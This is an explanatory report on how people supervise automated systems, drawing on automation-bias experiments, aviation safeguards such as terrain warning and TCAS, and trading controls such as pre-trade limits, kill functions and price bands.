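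Switching control between person and machine more often isn't necessarily better. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (2019), a literature review, describes an experiment in which control alternated in cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder. In a driving simulator, another team returned control to drivers either on a fixed schedule or when they had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better after the scheduled handovers. This favours a simple timetable, although the result concerns how well people drove, not whether they noticed faults.

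### Letting people see the machine fail

Letting people see a machine fail is much more effective than telling them it can, according to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and excluded one who didn't follow instructions. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

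The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter made sure they knew. The others trained with an aid that worked perfectly. All the students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it first missed one. It later missed another and gave one wrong diagnosis.

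| Result | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference at the first missed fault was very large and statistically significant, even though the 18% was two people out of 11. By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning had nearly caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from training. In a cockpit, though, the first failure could be fatal, so it is better to learn this in a simulator.

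The training did not help students catch the aid's wrong diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid miss faults watched more closely when it was silent, but they trusted its diagnoses as much as before. In an earlier experiment by the same group, also with 24 participants, false diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to look for faults when the aid was silent. Training with one kind of failure therefore may not prepare people for another.

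These students took the test on the same day as their training. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that a failure affects people's later behaviour more strongly than a run of good results does. This is encouraging, but a pilot or a trader may see thousands of good results before the next failure.

An employer could keep supervisors in practice by inserting test faults into their ordinary work. If a machine fails once a year and the employer adds one test fault a week, the supervisor sees about 53 failures a year instead of one. Airport X-ray machines already do this by adding images of fictitious weapons to pictures of real bags. But the tests must not be able to cause a real emergency, since Hawaii's false alert began with an unannounced drill.

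The 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan can't show how much general training about a technology helps, because all the doctors had taken the course on using AI.

### Instructions to check

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check what the machine recommends. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment that compared three ways of doing this. In it, 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, used a flight simulation with an automated aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

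Skitka's team told one group of students that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and learned beforehand about both kinds of automation bias and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31, and the third 2.59.

Only the briefing made a statistically significant difference, but the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and it did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce. Showing half the participants the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid had no measurable effect on either kind of error.

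A prompt that appears every time doesn't show which instruction is wrong, much like the confirmation screen in Hawaii. The briefing probably worked better because it explained what could go wrong. This result modestly supports Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which expects the people overseeing a system to be aware of automation bias. But awareness reduced only one of the two errors, and a laboratory session can't show whether it would still help months later.

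### When a second person helps

In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone. One member of each pair tracked the target and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the displays and did multiplication problems. Both had been told they were responsible for monitoring.

A parallel NASA study of pilots working in pairs also found that automation bias persisted. It included no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduces these errors. The student experiment did compare people working alone with pairs, but with 48 crews of each size it could have missed a small benefit.

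One possible reason is that people try less hard when they share a job. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone. A second reason is that two people looking at the same cue tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose each of two people misses 40% of a machine's failures. If they make their mistakes independently, both will miss

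0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

Now suppose that in 30% of failures a misleading display fools them both. To keep each person's total at 40%, each must miss about 14% of the other failures. If those misses are independent, the pair misses

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 31%

The second person now catches less than a quarter of what the first one misses. Replacing one of them with someone more diligent would make little difference, because in most of the remaining failures the display misleads everybody. A separate source of information would help more.

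Independent information can help even when only one person is checking. Citigroup's trader first checked a figure that only repeated the number they had typed, so it would have matched however wrong the entry was. The desk's overall position, which revealed the error, came from the trades themselves.

Review by someone who took no part in the original decision can also help. In EASA's simulator trials, a returning pilot who had not helped choose the diversion airport corrected the wrong choice, although this is one anecdote and the correction came late. To stay independent, a second checker should form a view from the raw information before seeing the machine's answer or the first person's.

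### Accountability for the right result

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation bias errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for a narrower goal, such as responding quickly, did not have the same benefit.

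Checking takes time, so a trader has a reason to click through warnings if held accountable mainly for delays, and to read them if held accountable for mistaken orders. Making someone accountable may therefore do little good unless the organisation is clear about what they are accountable for.

Mosier and colleagues also tried imposing accountability on the airline pilots in their simulator study, but it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and pilots who feel accountable may simply be more careful people. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Airline pilots already answer for their flying, so a further demand from an experimenter may add little, and the study of pilots was small.

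This kind of accountability differs from blaming the nearest operator after an accident. It can help only if people know beforehand what they must answer for and have some control over it. In the 2026 drone experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash. This suggests that holding people accountable without giving them control may weaken the attitude that Mosier's careful pilots had.

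### What airlines do

Airlines began training crews in teamwork after accidents in which the information needed to prevent the crash was available in the cockpit. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but the captain did not act in time. NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979, and United introduced a training programme in 1981. The FAA has required major airlines to provide this training, called crew resource management, since 1998.

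The training teaches captains to invite challenges, and other crew members to make them clearly and repeat them if necessary. Crews also practise dividing tasks so that somebody keeps flying the aircraft while others deal with a fault. This directly addresses the failure on Eastern 401. The training would help less when both pilots have misunderstood the same display, because neither would see a reason to challenge the other.

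Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of team training in aviation in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and often changed their behaviour in simulators or on the job. The reviewers could not determine whether it had made flying safer.

This is difficult mostly because accidents are rare. Suppose crews without the training have one accident per million flights and the training prevents a fifth of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 350 million flights with the training and 350 million without it. The 1981 task force had a decade of American records, which covered only about 19 million departures by two-person crews. Accident rates have fallen since then, but aircraft, engines, simulators and warning systems have also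 improved, so nobody can credit the whole decline to teamwork.

Airlines also assign a defined job to the pilot who is not flying. In 2003, the FAA's guidance on cockpit procedures changed this pilot's title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", and federal rules now require that pilot to carry out monitoring duties. Many of these duties involve callouts. The monitoring pilot might announce that the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude or that its speed is too low, and the other pilot responds.

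A callout gives a pilot a specific task at a specific moment instead of a vague duty to pay attention, and the other pilot can notice if it is missed. Callouts can also work when nobody fully understands the automation. A prompt callout of the falling speed might have saved Asiana 214.

But crews don't always follow procedures. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Key Dismukes and Ben Berman watched crews from a spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary airline flights. They recorded 899 departures from procedure, or about 15 per flight, including many late or missing callouts. Most had no serious consequences, and most went uncorrected by the crew. The observers' presence may have made crews more careful, so the number on unobserved flights could be higher. Pilots can also make a callout from habit without taking in the number, just as Bainbridge's operators could log a reading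 without noticing it.

People may monitor better if they do other tasks at less critical times. A 2014 Flight Safety Foundation guide advised crews to identify the parts of a flight where an error would leave little time for recovery, such as a descent close to the ground, and to do paperwork and programming at other times. This advice is sensible because competing tasks badly impaired monitoring in the laboratory, but it is based more on expert judgement than on a trial.

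### Flying by hand

In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because it was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken their skills. Its circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines have a policy on manual flying and train pilots to manage and monitor the aircraft's path and speed with or without automation. The circular is guidance, so airlines can comply with the regulations in other ways.

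Hand-flying resembles the 1996 experiment, in which participants took over a task for ten minutes and later had to monitor the same task. However, an airline pilot who switches off the autopilot may still follow a route and steering instructions from the computer. This gives the pilot practice in handling the aircraft but much less in working out where it should be.

Casner's pilots were better at handling the aircraft than at navigating, so a policy aimed only at more hand-flying time could improve handling, the skill that needs it less. Navigating by radio beacon in a simulator with the flight director off would exercise navigation directly.

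The other difference is workload. In a busy area, the pilot flying by hand has less attention for other tasks, so the monitoring pilot has to take on more of them. Airlines therefore have reason to limit practice to quiet conditions. A manual-flying policy plausibly helps, but the evidence is indirect, because Casner and colleagues did not compare airlines with different policies. The FAA's guidance also comes with no trial showing that pilots who follow it have fewer accidents.

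### At the transmitter and the trading desk

An alarm suits a busy radio presenter better than regular meter readings. An engineer could test the presenter's response by sending a false high-power reading to the control panel while the transmitter runs normally. The presenter would practise identifying the fault and saying what to do, without taking the station off the air.

A second person watching the same panel would cost a lot and add little. A separate receiver that measures the broadcast signal could reveal a fault that the transmitter's own meters had missed. The station usually has at least three minutes to act, and someone who knows how can switch the transmitter off in that time. For interference with a three-hour limit, that person could telephone an engineer first.

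A trading desk can't practically return the whole task to a person, since nobody can send hundreds of orders a second by hand. But a trader could write down the expected size and direction of a position, and someone else could compare this with the trades reaching the firm's accounts. Staff could also practise with recordings of past failures, which would include deciding when to disconnect a program they don't yet understand. Knight's staff needed practice at making that decision more than at noticing strange trades.

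Compliance staff need enough technical knowledge to use such a drill. If the less knowledgeable staff described in the FCA's 2025 review gave a second approval, they might just repeat the developer's view. A useful drill would measure how long compliance staff take to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the program. The firm could repeat it months later to see whether any improvement lasts.

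The time available limits how much these measures can achieve. Suppose practice raises the chance that a supervisor notices a fault from 50% to 90%, and the supervisor then correctly diagnoses it 80% of the time. The table shows the results of the rescue formula for a slowly building fault and for a burst of bad orders.

| Type of fault | Chance of correcting it in time, once diagnosed | Rescue before practice | Rescue after practice |
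|---|---|---|---|
| Slow build-up | 80% | 32% | 58% |
| Burst of orders | 5% | 2% | 4% |

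## Which automatic limits worked where supervision did not?

Practice can do little to help a supervisor stop a burst of bad orders, because the failure is over before the person can act. An automatic device can respond in time, but someone still has to set it up, maintain it and deal with whatever it stops. The table shows how that work varies.

| What the device does | Example | What remains for a person |
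|---|---|---|
| Warns | Terrain warning in a cockpit | Believe the warning and act on it within seconds |
| Blocks | Broker's software that rejects an order | Choose the limit beforehand and review rejected orders |
| Pauses | Five-minute halt in trading a share | Decide what to do before trading resumes |
| Takes control | Software that moves an aircraft's controls | Recognise a wrong action and override it |

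A warning changes nothing until somebody acts, so it is not strictly an automatic limit. The best cockpit warnings come close because they identify both the problem and the action to take, so the pilot has little left to diagnose.

### Terrain warning

Qualified crews sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it is. According to the FAA (1998), studies in the early 1970s found that a ground proximity warning system could have prevented many of these accidents. The FAA began requiring the system on large airliners in the mid-1970s.

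The early system bounced radio waves off the ground below to measure the aircraft's height, and warned the crew if the ground was getting closer too quickly. It could not detect terrain ahead, so the crew might have only a few seconds to react to a steep mountainside. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the warning began, and 159 people died.

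The newer terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position, altitude and direction with a stored map of the terrain. It projects the flight path forward and typically gives a caution about a minute before a possible impact, then the warning "pull up" about half a minute before. The pilot then switches off the autopilot, applies full power, raises the nose and climbs until the aircraft is clear. The FAA (2000) required this system because it warns much earlier than the older system, detects terrain ahead and keeps working when the aircraft is set up to land. The rule covers turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats, and operators had until 29 March 2005 to comply, according to NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*.

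Two government studies concluded that the newer system could have prevented 95–100% of the accidents they analysed, according to *TAWS* (2006), a report to an American aviation safety group. This estimate depends on crews responding properly.

The accident record points the same way but contains few cases. In the ten years before the deadline, two scheduled American airline flights in aircraft with at least ten passenger seats ended in fatal crashes of this kind. One was at Cali and the other was at Kirksville, Missouri, where 13 people died in October 2004. There were none in the following 20 years. If the risk had stayed the same throughout those 30 years, the chance that both crashes would fall in the first ten is

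1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 11%

so these flights alone can't rule out luck. Satellite navigation, better guidance on approaches, low-altitude alarms for controllers and crew training also improved over the period. Some airlines had installed the newer system well before 2005, which blurs the comparison further. The evidence for terrain warning is still good, because the studies and the accident record agree and the reason it should work is clear.

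A warning system can also fail because the crew does not believe it. In May 2012 the pilots of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the terrain warning because they thought its map was faulty. The aircraft hit Mount Salak, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the crew could have avoided the mountain by acting within 24 seconds of the first warning.

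Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that works whether or not the pilot believes the aircraft is in danger. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Unnecessary interventions are rare because the system waits until the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would normally have acted. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had passed out. This is strong evidence that the system works in fighters, but airliners can't manoeuvre as sharply, so an airliner's system would have to intervene earlier and would probably make more mistakes. Software that takes control can also be dangerous when it acts on data from a faulty sensor, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

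### How aircraft agree to avoid each other

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends a radio signal to each nearby aircraft's transponder, a device that replies automatically with information such as altitude. TCAS calculates the other aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes and uses its antenna to determine the direction. Every second, it recalculates how soon the two aircraft will be closest to each other.

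*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the TCAS warning times for aircraft above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft will pass too close together, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The pilots normally have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

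After a series of collisions and near misses, the United States required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats from the end of 1993. Most of Europe followed in 2000, with exceptions until September 2001.

### Überlingen: the controller and TCAS disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had working TCAS, and a Swiss centre in Zurich was controlling them. The table follows the BFU's timeline.

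| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS says "climb" just as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS says "descend", and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports the TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
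| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb", but the descent continues | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

TCAS asks each crew for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If both crews had followed it for just 20 seconds at that speed, they would have separated by

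2 × 1,500 feet per minute × 20/60 minutes = 1,000 feet

Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction therefore made the situation worse. If he had noticed nothing, the Tupolev's crew would probably have received only the advisory to climb.

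The controller had too little support to supervise effectively. He was working at two screens on two radio frequencies because his colleague was resting, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual alert for aircraft on conflicting paths. The audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received a similar alert more than two minutes before the collision. The Karlsruhe centre telephoned Zurich 11 times but could not get through, and under its rules it could not instruct the aircraft without first contacting the Zurich controller.

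The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller, since their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The international rules were ambiguous, and national regulators and equipment makers interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization later adopted this priority, according to Code7700's *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

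This rule makes sense because the advisories come as a pair, so a pilot who rejects one may steer into the path of an aircraft whose pilot is obeying the other. The controller might have a better view of the surrounding traffic, but a TCAS unit has more up-to-date information about the immediate conflict and can coordinate with the unit in the other aircraft.

Crews may not follow even a clear rule. Swiss investigators found that two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other in June 2011, after one crew began to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a news report that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum. Engineers had developed a change to TCAS before the Überlingen collision. Eurocontrol found that the change would have reversed the advisories once the Tupolev kept descending, and prevented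 the collision if the Boeing's crew had responded.

TCAS can't help with an aircraft whose transponder is off. In September 2006 a Gol airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil after the jet's transponder had stopped transmitting, and all 154 people on the airliner died. TCAS also doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground. When a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the jet's TCAS had announced traffic about 20 seconds earlier, but the jet was too low for it to advise a manoeuvre. The strong evidence for TCAS therefore applies mainly to conflicts where both aircraft have working equipment and enough height, and both crews obey.

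### Stopping an order before it leaves the broker

An automatic check can stop a bad order without anyone having to react. Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without going through the broker's systems. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as the Market Access Rule, requires brokers with direct access to a market to limit their financial exposure systematically, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. JD Supra explains that the checks must be automatic and take place before the trade.

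The broker's software must reject an order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders with an out-of-range price or size and orders that look like accidental duplicates. Other checks cover legal restrictions, such as whether the customer may trade a particular share.

Suppose a broker lets a customer have up to $5 million at risk. The customer has bought $3.2 million of shares today and has unfilled orders to buy another $1.1 million. The customer's program now sends an order for 20,000 shares at $50:

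$3.2 million + $1.1 million + (20,000 × $50) = $5.3 million

The software rejects the order. If it had counted only completed purchases, the total would have been $4.2 million and the order would have gone through. A fast program could then send many more orders before the first ones filled. The SEC therefore expects brokers to count the orders they send, not just the trades that result.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of its financial checks, so a customer can't raise its own limit to get an order through. The broker may buy the software from an outside supplier. It may also hand certain legal checks to a customer that is also a broker, but only if that customer is better placed to do them and isn't trading for itself, according to SEC staff guidance summarised by National Law Review.

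The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule, a requirement DFIN (2026) stresses as a matter of accountability. This gives someone with power over budgets and staff a reason to ask whether the limits work, but the certificate can't stop an order and can become a routine signature. The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when its program ran out of control, and Knight's $2 million limit still wasn't connected to its orders. The SEC also found Knight's certification defective.

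### Setting the limit

A limit that is too high is a nominal control, because the software runs properly but stops almost nothing. The examination findings for 2026 in FINRA's *Market Access Rule* include unreasonable capital limits for trading desks and unreasonable credit limits for institutional customers. Some firms left certain types of order out of their price checks. Others used a supplier's controls without understanding how they worked, or let an exchange set their limits without taking part in the decision.

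Relying on someone else's control in this way is a form of automation complacency. The broker assumes that the exchange will stop a bad order, while the exchange may assume that the broker has set a sensible limit. FINRA lists ways that controls fail but does not say how many firms had these problems, so its list cannot be used to judge how common they are.

Low limits have costs too. Suppose a firm can choose between a limit of $5 million and one of $50 million. The lower limit blocks one good order on each of 250 trading days a year, at a cost of $1,000 each time. Once every ten years, it saves the firm $10 million when a program runs out of control.

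Cost of false stops: 250 × $1,000 = $250,000 a year

Average saving: $10 million ÷ 10 = $1 million a year

The lower limit is clearly worth having. But the staff would see about 2,500 false stops for every real one, and many of them might never see the limit prevent a loss. They would be tempted to raise it, so someone who isn't responsible for the lost orders should have to approve any increase.

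The case for automatic blocks is strong. At Citigroup, they stopped about $255 billion of the mistaken $444 billion basket before it reached the trading algorithm. The evidence for the Market Access Rule as a whole is weaker, because nobody has cleanly compared similar brokers with and without it. Knight was subject to the rule but lacked a working block.

### Kill functions

A kill function cancels a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones, which is useful when bad orders have already reached the market. European rules require a trading firm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, in every market. Some exchanges offer their own kill functions, which can work even if the firm's computers have frozen.

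If a person has to trigger it, a kill function can't act until that person notices the problem and decides to stop trading:

loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel)

Suppose a program loses $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's average. Its supervisor takes five minutes to notice, ten to decide and one to cancel, so the firm loses $160 million. A button that cancels everything instantly would save only $10 million. A clear instruction to stop first and investigate later could cut the decision to one minute and save $90 million. If the kill function triggered automatically after 30 seconds, the firm would lose $5 million.

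The Market Access Rule is meant to help people notice problems sooner. It requires that a firm's surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, partly so that they can halt suspicious trading, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Regarding Risk Management Controls for Broker-Dealers*. But these reports don't help if nobody reads them, as happened with Knight's 97 emails.

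An automatic trigger can also stop a program that is working properly. If the kill function stops the program after it has bought shares but before it sells futures to offset the risk, the firm is left holding the shares without protection. A kill function also can't undo completed trades. These are good reasons to choose the trigger carefully and to have a person ready to manage the remaining positions. The evidence for kill functions is mostly arithmetic and a few incidents, and it is stronger for automatic triggers than for manual buttons.

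### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to the official account, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traders were already nervous when a fund began to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. As high-frequency traders bought and sold the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster.

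According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. In those 13 minutes, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, while investors buying to hold bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard halts trading when stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, would set each other off and push the price too far. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying, according to the official report quoted in Drum (2010). The price stabilised and began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

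Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why the market has fallen, so the pause replaced human supervision at that moment instead of giving supervisors time to act. It probably helped by giving trading programs time to update their prices and new buy orders time to arrive.

The timing is striking, and the SEC and CFTC (2010) also said in slides presented later that month that the rebound began with the pause. But this was a single event, and prices might have turned at about the same time anyway. Individual shares had no such pause. Many kept falling after the futures recovered, and some briefly traded for a penny. This supports the case for pausing, although thinly traded shares might have behaved differently from a popular future even with a pause. The evidence that the five-second pause worked is therefore only suggestive.

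### Price bands

In June 2010 the SEC approved trial circuit breakers for individual shares. In May 2012 it approved the system that replaced them, called limit up-limit down, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. This system sets a price band for each share and prevents trades outside it.

*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how the price band worked in 2015. The band moves with a reference price, usually the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares and heavily traded funds, the band is 5% either side for most of the day, though in 2015 it was 10% in the first 15 minutes. Most other shares have bands twice as wide.

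If a large company's reference price is $40, its shares can trade only between $38 and $42. An accidental order to sell at $10 can't go through at that price. If the lowest price sellers will accept falls to $38 and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes. That is enough time for a person to check the news and cancel a mistaken order, but probably not to investigate a complicated fault.

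### The halts of 24 August 2015

The first severe test came on Monday, August 24, 2015, after fears about China's economy had pushed prices down. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that E-Mini futures fell 5% before the market opened, the most their exchange allowed overnight. Price bands caused 1,278 trading halts that day. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80% of them involved exchange-traded products. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments but trade like a share.

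Gerig and Murphy found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs, or 19%, paused at least once. ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and ETFs that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely as those that lost the fewest. In the 926 ETFs they studied closely, most first pauses came in the first 15 minutes, when the bands were at their widest.

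Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. On the morning of August 24, they often couldn't tell what the holdings were worth. Nearly half of the underlying securities had not started trading when the New York exchange opened, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Many traders withdrew, ETF prices fell, and trading halts then kept out people who might have corrected those prices.

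The reference price could make this worse. According to the fund manager Global X, the system could use the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell if a share had no normal opening trade. Suppose an ETF's holdings are worth $100 a share, but the only buyer offers $60 and the cheapest seller asks $100. The reference price is then $80, and a 10% band allows trades only between $72 and $88, which excludes the correct price of $100.

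Prices really were moving violently, so the halts were not simply false alarms. But Gerig and Murphy examined which ETFs paused, not whether pausing helped, and no similar ETFs traded without price bands for comparison. The exchanges' inconsistent responses also made matters worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). Later changes standardised how trading resumes after a halt and ended the periods when shares could trade without bands.

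Price bands almost certainly prevent trades at absurd prices if the reference price is sensible. The evidence that trading pauses calm a falling market is much weaker.

### Bands for overnight trading

The most recent evaluation, the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, concluded from trading in 2025 that the bands needed no further adjustment. FINRA and the exchanges that operate the system are responsible for the plan, so the report is partly a review of their own work.

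Several exchanges intend to start overnight trading, and in 2026 the SEC approved price bands for those hours, to be phased in, after receiving no public comments on the proposal. The bands will cover 9 pm to 4 am, and each share's main exchange will calculate them, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. Both the new trading hours and the bands are expected to begin on 6 December 2026, according to the LULD Plan.

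An automatic limit may be especially valuable at night, when fewer people are likely to be watching. But there are probably fewer orders then too, so a single trade could move the price to the edge of its band without anything being wrong. A useful evaluation would compare how often prices returned to their earlier level after a pause with how often they did so after nearly triggering one.
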